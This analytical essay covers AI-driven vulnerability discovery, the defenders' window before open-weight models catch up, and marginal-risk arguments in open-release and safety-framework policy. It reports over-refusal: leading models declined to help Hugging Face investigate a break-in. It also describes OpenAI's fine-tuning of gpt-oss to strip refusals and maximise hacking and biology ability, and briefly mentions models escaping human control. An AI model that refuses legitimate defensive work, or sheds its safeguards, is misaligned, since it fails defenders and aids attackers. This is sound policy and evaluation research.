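*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what people can do once a capability has spread. Controlling which models companies build gets harder as more companies become able to build them, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation as well, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation can make harmful use less likely, stop it from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. For ransomware, these measures could be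 prosecutions, patches and backups, respectively. The three kinds of measure correspond roughly to the three terms of the harm formula: attempts, chance of success and damage per success.

Defences take time to adapt. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed that some of this time comes from the gradual fall in the cost of a new capability. The first company to reach the capability usually spends a great deal, and the cost then falls for everyone else. Keeping the capability scarce would need increasingly intrusive controls. Toner calls the period in which the cost falls an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments and companies should use it to strengthen their defences. For a capability that appears first in a closed model, the buffer is much the same as the preparation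 window.

For a software flaw, defenders have used the window successfully if:

time to find + time to fix + time to install < preparation window

Early access to the closed model can shorten the first two terms, but it does much less to shorten the third, which depends on millions of computer owners.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could look for flaws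 in their own code. It supported the project with up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that withholding a model like Mythos Preview "only buys time", because other companies will soon build similar ones. It also reports that at least one group accessed Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Defenders had almost no time to prepare before that group had access.

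Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open models caught up with closed ones at finding software flaws. He said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that if the number of flaws is huge but finite, defenders can find and fix them, leaving less for later models to discover. But if every new model finds kinds of flaws nobody had imagined, defenders will have to start again with each release.

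Firefox offers some support for the hopeful version. Mozilla fixed, in one release, Firefox 150, 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It fixed 423 security flaws in April as a whole, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the flaws Mozilla described was 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, although an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over a computer.

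More than 100 people contributed code to this work, and others checked the reports and managed the releases. Mozilla had also built its system for finding and sorting flaws around earlier models, so it could switch to Mythos Preview immediately. Few other projects have as many engineers or an update system that reaches most users within days.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports Mozilla's view that Mythos was as good as elite security researchers but did not find entirely new kinds of flaws. This also fits a large but finite supply of flaws, but it is too early to know, because Mozilla says it has not yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox.

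### Whether the new model made the difference

A surge in fixes could come from more spending on the search for flaws, even if Mythos Preview was not much better at finding them than its predecessors. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and Daybreak, OpenAI's own programme for defenders, added to it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same scale.

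The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic probably did more to delay attackers' ability to turn flaws into working attacks than their ability to find flaws. A startup called AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, but attackers evidently had some of this ability already.

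In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its claims. He also pointed out that owners had patched almost none of the flaws.

### How many reported flaws got fixed

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and tracked the results on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

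| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458. If the projects kept fixing flaws at their average rate between those dates, clearing that backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

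In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It normally gives a project 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many of the flaws were still within that period. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for the flaws reported by then, about 61% of those flaws would have had no known patch. Some of these had unannounced fixes, and others were never real flaws.

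False alarms are a growing problem because Anthropic now sends many reports that no person has checked. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 findings by hand. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for everything in bulk. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

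VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, a detailed list separate from the dashboard. The two also disagreed in September, when Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, which could explain part of the gap, but Garrity suspects that nobody reviews it carefully enough. The September analysis also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the projects' maintainers rated 51.3% of them that way.

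VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than the company suggested. The count is also consistent with the programme having worked, since a flaw that the software's maker fixes before attackers learn of it will seldom lead to an attack.

Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 public entries in its ledger, or 23%, as duplicates. Some may be repeats within its own results, but Garrity had predicted that other people would find many of the flaws while those flaws waited in the queue. By comparison, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret stockpile each year. If AI models lead different people to the same flaws, an attacker is more likely to have soon found a flaw that a defender finds first. Fixing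 that flaw then prevents more harm, and leaving it unfixed after it is reported becomes more dangerous.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster than volunteers. In three weeks, users of a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched more than 2,100 flaws. The slow results in open-source projects are therefore probably due more to a shortage of people than to the limits of AI.

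On 2 June, Anthropic said it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also promised to shift gradually from finding flaws to getting them fixed. Most schools, hospitals and small utilities will still have to wait for their suppliers to send a patch and then find somebody to install it.

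### Z.ai's two-week delay

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, and Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity.

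GLM-5.3's weights became available on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored almost as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so defenders had less than five months to prepare for the ability that test measures. They may have had longer to prepare for attacks on whole networks, where open models have tended to be further behind.

If a Glasswing partner found a flaw on 7 April and released a patch two weeks later, about 14% of the vulnerable computers would still have lacked the patch on 28 August, assuming the 45-day half-life from Nappa and colleagues' study. With the same two-week delay, a flaw found on 1 July would have left about half of them unpatched on that date. The machines that are patched very late would raise both figures, while automatic updates would lower them.

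Z.ai's two-week delay was much too short to change this. If a software maker had released a patch on the day of the announcement, four-fifths of the vulnerable computers would still have lacked it when the weights came out. The delay may have helped security partners find some important flaws first, and it gave the company time to improve the model's refusals. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

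### Black October

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of the computer hosting a website. GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, also disclosed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating. Several other serious disclosures and break-ins became public within days, and people began to call the episode "Black October". International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026) describes emergency patching, government warnings and temporary website outages.

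Defenders had known about the two PHP flaws for two months. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that Calif, a Californian security company, found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol while working for Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to secure open-source software. The security company Wiz found both independently. Those who knew kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix and warned organisations that would need time to install it.

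The secrecy failed shortly before the fix was ready. A video of the exploit leaked, details appeared on a public forum, and the security company Chainguard published repaired versions of PHP more than six hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Amazon's report that attacks had begun by 17 October, four days before the official release. Some sites shut down until they could install the fix. The Internet Archive went offline but was running again within about a day. Its founder said the staff had used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, and had simulated attacks using models run on their own computers.

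An audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that the PHP developers left it unfixed because they had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix, and saw no practical way to exploit it. Better models have since made exploiting it practical. Old lists of flaws judged harmless may therefore include many that are now dangerous.

Chainguard's account shows that a secret can spread quickly without a full leak if people know where to look. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night its staff gave a leading AI model a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same problem.

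OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process for such cases. The developers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, including by using AI to look for ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that protect many others, bring in governments, share the information more widely, and help users install the patch after its release. Each stage protects more people on the day of the release, but adds people who could leak the secret. Zorz points out that there may be little time for this if attackers can get tools almost as capable as the ones that found the flaw.

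### Whether open models were involved

Security companies made the known discoveries behind PHP2Shell using closed models, which Silcock names as GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. To that extent, Black October was defenders' work becoming public all at once. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written summary of a newsletter, relays an estimate by Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, that only 4 of about 16 major incidents had happened that week, and that the others had been found earlier and were now being disclosed.

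*Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used the GitLab flaw against the project behind the Alpine Linux operating system. GLM-5.3 had been available for 50 days when Amazon saw the first PHP attacks, so attackers could have used it. They could also have used a closed model, found the flaws by hand, or learned of them from someone else. None of the accounts of these attacks identifies an open-weight model.

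Reports of "open-source AI agents" can also mislead, because an open-source agent can run on a closed model. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Le Fil IA mentions a China-aligned group that used an open-source hacking agent against the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. Neither report says which model the attackers used.

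The lack of evidence that open models have contributed to attacks is only weak evidence that they haven't, because misuse of closed models is much easier to detect. In 2025, Anthropic exposed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. If the group had used an open model, investigators might have had no provider records to check, and would have had to identify the model from traces on a victim's network or from a seized computer. Open models may have played a larger part in attacks than the public record suggests, but nobody has shown that they did.

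### A head start for some defenders, or access for all

AISI concludes from its measurements that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's leading cyber abilities may be available without the same safeguards. On this view, the months before an open release help defenders, who can use the closed model while most attackers cannot. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on the day of the PHP fix, similarly says that "we are in a defender's window". That window had closed in August for abilities like those of GLM-5.3, but it was still open for abilities that only the best closed models had.

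The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* for much wider access, because defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so AI adds less to what they can do. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI. AI that helps criminals deceive people had also been widely available for years without transforming crime.

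The first of Saxe's two recommendations is to make the strongest closed models widely available while watching for abuse. This seems well supported, because serious attackers have reason to avoid a service that may block them, and refusals can stop honest defenders from doing their jobs. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

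The second recommendation is for American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Saxe accepts that this would give attackers more ability that nobody can monitor, but thinks it is more dangerous for Western companies to rely on Chinese models to run commands on their servers. The argument therefore also depends on how safe the Chinese models are. Someone could agree that open models help attackers more than defenders and still support the recommendation, or reject it because they consider the Chinese models safe enough.

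The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar disagreement. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

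Glasswing's record supports part of each case. Defenders found far more flaws than before, as Saxe would expect, and the companies with the most engineers fixed many of them. But wider access to models would do little for a volunteer who already has hundreds of unread reports. Saxe's priorities address this better than more searching would. They include closing administration pages exposed to the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and removing unnecessary account privileges. Like Mozilla's design change, these measures protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

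Saxe also wrote in July that the crisis others had predicted had not arrived. GLM-5.3 came out the following month, so that observation provides little evidence about open models as strong as Mythos Preview.

### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little had visibly changed. Lambert expected more attacks from an open Mythos Preview, but thought they would look like a faster version of existing trends. The prediction that current open models would cause unprecedented harm was testable, and it seemed likely to fail.

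On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous about it, and said "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability but not disaster. Lambert took the reports of exhausted emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, and saw an exploit such as GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox as only one step towards harm.

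Repairs made before GLM-5.3's release weaken the comparison between the two models. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, Glasswing's partners had been repairing software for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. An open release of Mythos Preview in April would have come before those repairs. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore show that the preparation helped, but they cannot show that it was unnecessary. A few weeks is also a short period to judge by, because evidence of an attack can take a long time to surface.

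Still, the strongest predictions have not come true. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. By the end of October, people had been able to download a model with comparable results on exploit tests for two months, and no one had traced a disaster to it.

### Why biological defences take longer

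Just Security notes that early access for defenders suits cyber risks unusually well, because a model that finds flaws can help fix them almost as easily. Other dangers may need a different response, most importantly biological ones, because people have no equivalent of a software update to protect them from a new disease.

There is some evidence that open models are becoming more capable in biology too. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks with both good and harmful uses. But a test of knowledge is a weaker measure of what someone could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with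 about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models seemed to help with some individual steps, and newer models may help more.

The need for laboratory work gives defenders time that they don't have against a software exploit, which can reach thousands of computers within hours. It also gives them places to intervene, such as companies that make DNA to order, where orders can be screened. A 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues led to something close to a software patch for this screening. The researchers used AI tools to create designs for altered versions of harmful proteins, and found that screening software missed many of them. They told the software's makers in confidence, as they would have with a zero-day vulnerability. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

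As of 2025, most countries let DNA suppliers decide whether to screen orders. Laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines, which further weakens screening as a safeguard. Closing these gaps requires laws and international agreements, which usually take years.

Vaccines are slower than patches even when everything goes well. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. Although that was unusually fast, most people in the world still had to wait until 2021 or later for a dose. The preparation window between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was less than half as long as the time it took to develop that vaccine.

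Vaccine developers also need to know which disease to target. Mozilla can search its own code for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks, but nobody can vaccinate a population against every virus that someone might make. Defenders can prepare more generally by stockpiling protective masks, improving ventilation, detecting outbreaks early and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. These measures would help against many diseases, including natural ones. But a government that waits until a closed model shows a dangerous biological ability would have only a few months to put them in place before an open model might match that ability.

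## Judging a model by its lead over the alternatives

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If it had held them back for a year, and another developer had published an equally capable open model after one month, criminals willing to use the other model would have waited only that month. The remaining eleven months would have prevented little harm. Many developers and researchers judge open releases this way, by a model's lead over those already available. They argue that when people can already get an equally capable model, withholding another protects hardly anyone and denies lawful users its benefits.

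The Liberator's plans are dangerous, but a website that reposts them today adds almost nothing to the harm people can do with them, because other sites already have the same file. Whether releasing an AI model also adds little harm depends on what the alternatives are and who would use them.

### Where the argument comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* set out a method for testing this argument in 2024, when American and European officials were debating whether to restrict open models. It adapts the method from computer security, where analysts describe a specific threat before deciding how to defend against it. For targeted phishing emails, an analyst would describe who sends them and how, then find out how much of this fraud already happens without open models and how much of it spam filters stop. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models add to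 the fraud, consider how easily defences could adjust, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

Most earlier research fell short of this standard. The paper examined studies of seven kinds of misuse, from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven. For instance, a study might show that a model gives accurate answers about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on the internet. The paper adds that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

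The paper also covered cases where open models could add more than a little risk. It gave sexual images of particular people as an example of a new risk, and warned that AI-made child abuse images could overwhelm the police. The way people have used Stable Diffusion since then suggests that both concerns were reasonable.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, applied similar reasoning in a report on open models that President Biden had requested. The agency compared their risks with those of closed models and older technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the time or to rule out future restrictions, so it advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. The report came two years before GLM-5.3 could build an attack on a complete browser.

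### How much harm a release brings forward

The harm a release adds depends on how long the model's lead over the alternatives lasts. Suppose people use a released model to do 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, or 240 units in all. If the developer had withheld it, an equal open model would have appeared after 5 months, and everyone would have used that instead. The harm in the other 19 months would have happened either way, so the release adds only 5 × 10 = 50 units.

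Now suppose that people responsible for 40% of the harm would not have switched to the other model. The release also adds the harm they do in the remaining 19 months:

added harm = (10 × 5) + (10 × 0.4 × 19) = 50 + 76 = 126 units

The table gives the result for other assumptions.

| When an equal open model appears | Everyone would switch | 20% would not switch | 40% would not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
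| Already available | 0 | 48 | 96 |
| After 5 months | 50 | 88 | 126 |
| After 12 months | 120 | 144 | 168 |

At the same invented rate of harm, a model with no lead adds 96 units if 40% of misusers would not have switched to an alternative. That is almost twice as much as a model with a five-month lead adds if everyone would have switched. A lead as short as GLM-5.2's 41 days adds about 13 units if everyone would switch and about 104 if 40% would not. Yet developers who defend a release usually present evidence about capability, which is of little use for estimating how many misusers would switch.

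The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from a delay. Suppose they would use the five months to reduce the harm from the later model to 8 units a month. Withholding the first model would then prevent another 2 × 19 = 38 units of harm, provided that defenders would not have made the same improvements if the first model had been released.

A harder problem arises when the alternative depends on someone else's decision. Suppose two companies have equal models ready on the same day, and each expects the other to publish. If everyone would switch to the other model when one is withheld, each company can correctly calculate that its own release adds nothing, even though the two releases together add all 240 units.

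Courts have faced similar cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who breathed in asbestos at five mines, where the exposure at any two would have caused cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. An AI developer with no influence over its rivals might reasonably treat their releases as given, but a government that can regulate all the developers should compare the harm if they all release their models with the harm if none do.

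### Whether misusers would switch

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, set out conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without increasing misuse. Misusers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers wrote about companies' safeguards, but the same conditions apply to a decision to publish weights.

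They question the condition about awareness. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and people may choose a famous model over a more capable one. A release by a well-known company could therefore add harm even if an obscure developer had already published an equally capable model. Experienced hackers are probably better informed, as the quick interest in GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums suggests.

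According to Williams and colleagues, switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard. The difficulty also depends on the user. Someone who rents computing power can change language models easily, but image-makers who leave Stable Diffusion lose their add-ons. If 40% is the figure for users who would not switch, it could easily be too high for skilled hackers and too low for people who make sexual images.

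They think the condition about combining models is the least likely to hold. Different models have different strengths, and someone can split a harmful task so that a closed model handles the parts that look innocent. Suppose people can do 10 units of harm a month with either of two models and 13 with both. Publishing the second model then adds 3 units a month, or 72 over two years, even though it has no lead over the first.

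All three conditions concern deliberate misuse. The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, because a second unsafe chatbot exposes more people even if it is no worse than the first. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping human control, could together double the risk. The existence of one such model would be no reason to release another.

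### Why a monitored closed model is not an equal substitute

A model's lead can depend heavily on which alternative it is compared with. Stable Diffusion had no obvious lead over DALL-E 2 in the realism of its pictures. But OpenAI blocked requests for sexual images, so the only alternatives for people who wanted to make them were much weaker tools, and Stable Diffusion had a large lead over those.

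A closed model can still be a partial substitute, because safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose misusers could do 10 units of harm a month with an open model, and the provider of an equally capable closed model stops 80% of that harm. Misusers can already do 2 units with the closed model, so the open release adds at most 8. Monitoring may also deter people who fear the provider will report them, which would make the closed model an even poorer substitute.

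Some closed services have weak safeguards, as the widespread misuse of Grok showed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* warns against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer, and recommends examining how good its safeguards are. A sensible comparison would therefore use the help a misuser can get from a closed model in practice, given refusals, bans and the risk of being caught.

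Tse and colleagues, in a framework that Z.ai helped to write, base the testing of an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones. They recommend standard tests for a model on a par with them and would allow a simplified evaluation for one well below them. An open model could therefore qualify for lighter checks because closed models are far ahead, even if it is the strongest model that criminals can use without monitoring.

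Other parts of the framework partly make up for this. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced team could make the model do by training its weights further, and treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. But a developer who followed only the rule about closed models could do too little testing.

### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse

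OpenAI published an unusually detailed comparison of this kind when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what someone could do after removing the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

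The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. When they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, refusals fell to almost zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to web browsing, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

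The comparison models were three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed OpenAI model, o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what someone could achieve by getting around its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run a further set of biology tests.

| Test | gpt-oss after misuse training, compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
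|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why experiments failed | Worse | Better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
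| Professional-level hacking exercises | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | No comparison |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. After training, gpt-oss scored above the expert level on the long answers but still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Training on hacking made little difference. The score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching published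 code in private, but making them against a company's live systems would risk discovery.

### What the gpt-oss results justified

Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. They also relied on gpt-oss having performed below o3 overall. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", which in biology is the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

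The comparison with o3 supports a claim about absolute capability, since the public could not use a version of o3 that never refused. Only the comparisons with open models measure a lead over what misusers could get, and the researchers made those only for biology. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested on how far it led open models in biology and on its weakness in hacking.

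The three open rivals did not receive the same misuse training as gpt-oss, so the study underestimates what an attacker could do with them. The true lead of gpt-oss in biology was probably smaller than the scores suggest, which makes this flaw less worrying for the decision to release it. Other limits could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The hacking exercises included no real zero-days, and the researchers gave the model only basic tools, while a real attacker might find better ones. The researchers also caution that test scores don't measure how easy each model is to run and retrain, which affects whether people switch models.

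The alternatives changed even during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so only DeepSeek R1 represents open models in those results. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for basing its decision on a changing baseline and an internal framework, with no outside oversight. SecureBio and others gave OpenAI advice and test results, but none of them could overrule it.

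Özcan and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. This supports OpenAI's claim about marginal risk, since withholding gpt-oss would have delayed access to such abilities only briefly. But it also shows that each developer could use the others' releases to justify its own. Wallace and colleagues recognise that a series of small steps could lead to dangerous models, and they recommend also considering absolute risk.

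### How companies compare themselves with rivals

Companies also compare their models with competitors' when deciding how carefully to protect them. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from their account, and those companies' policies may have changed since.

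| Company and date of policy | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risks that other AI systems pose anyway | Whether to go ahead when risk across the industry is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A dangerous rival model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | How strongly it protects a model from theft |
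| Meta, February 2025 | What would happen without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the "critical" risk level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open models | Its overall assessment of risk |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as web search | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold |

Meta uses the comparison to define danger, so a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Taken literally, this rule has a problem when two companies release equal models on the same day. If either model would be enough for the catastrophe, neither is essential, so neither reaches the critical level. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

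OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has more conditions. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last promise limits how far one careless company can lower the standard, though OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a lot if the rival had almost none.

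These rules may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the framework's Critical threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for four days by then, but this is a poor test of the clause about rivals because Astra may have been much more capable. For biology, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, instead uses a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021.

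### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. A 2024 revision let it consider lower safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. But the company still promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did.

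Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

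Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must publish more information if it judges the risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee it, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total risk.

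Comparing itself with rivals can also make Anthropic more careful. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, it promises to match or exceed their protection, delaying its own models if necessary. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead.

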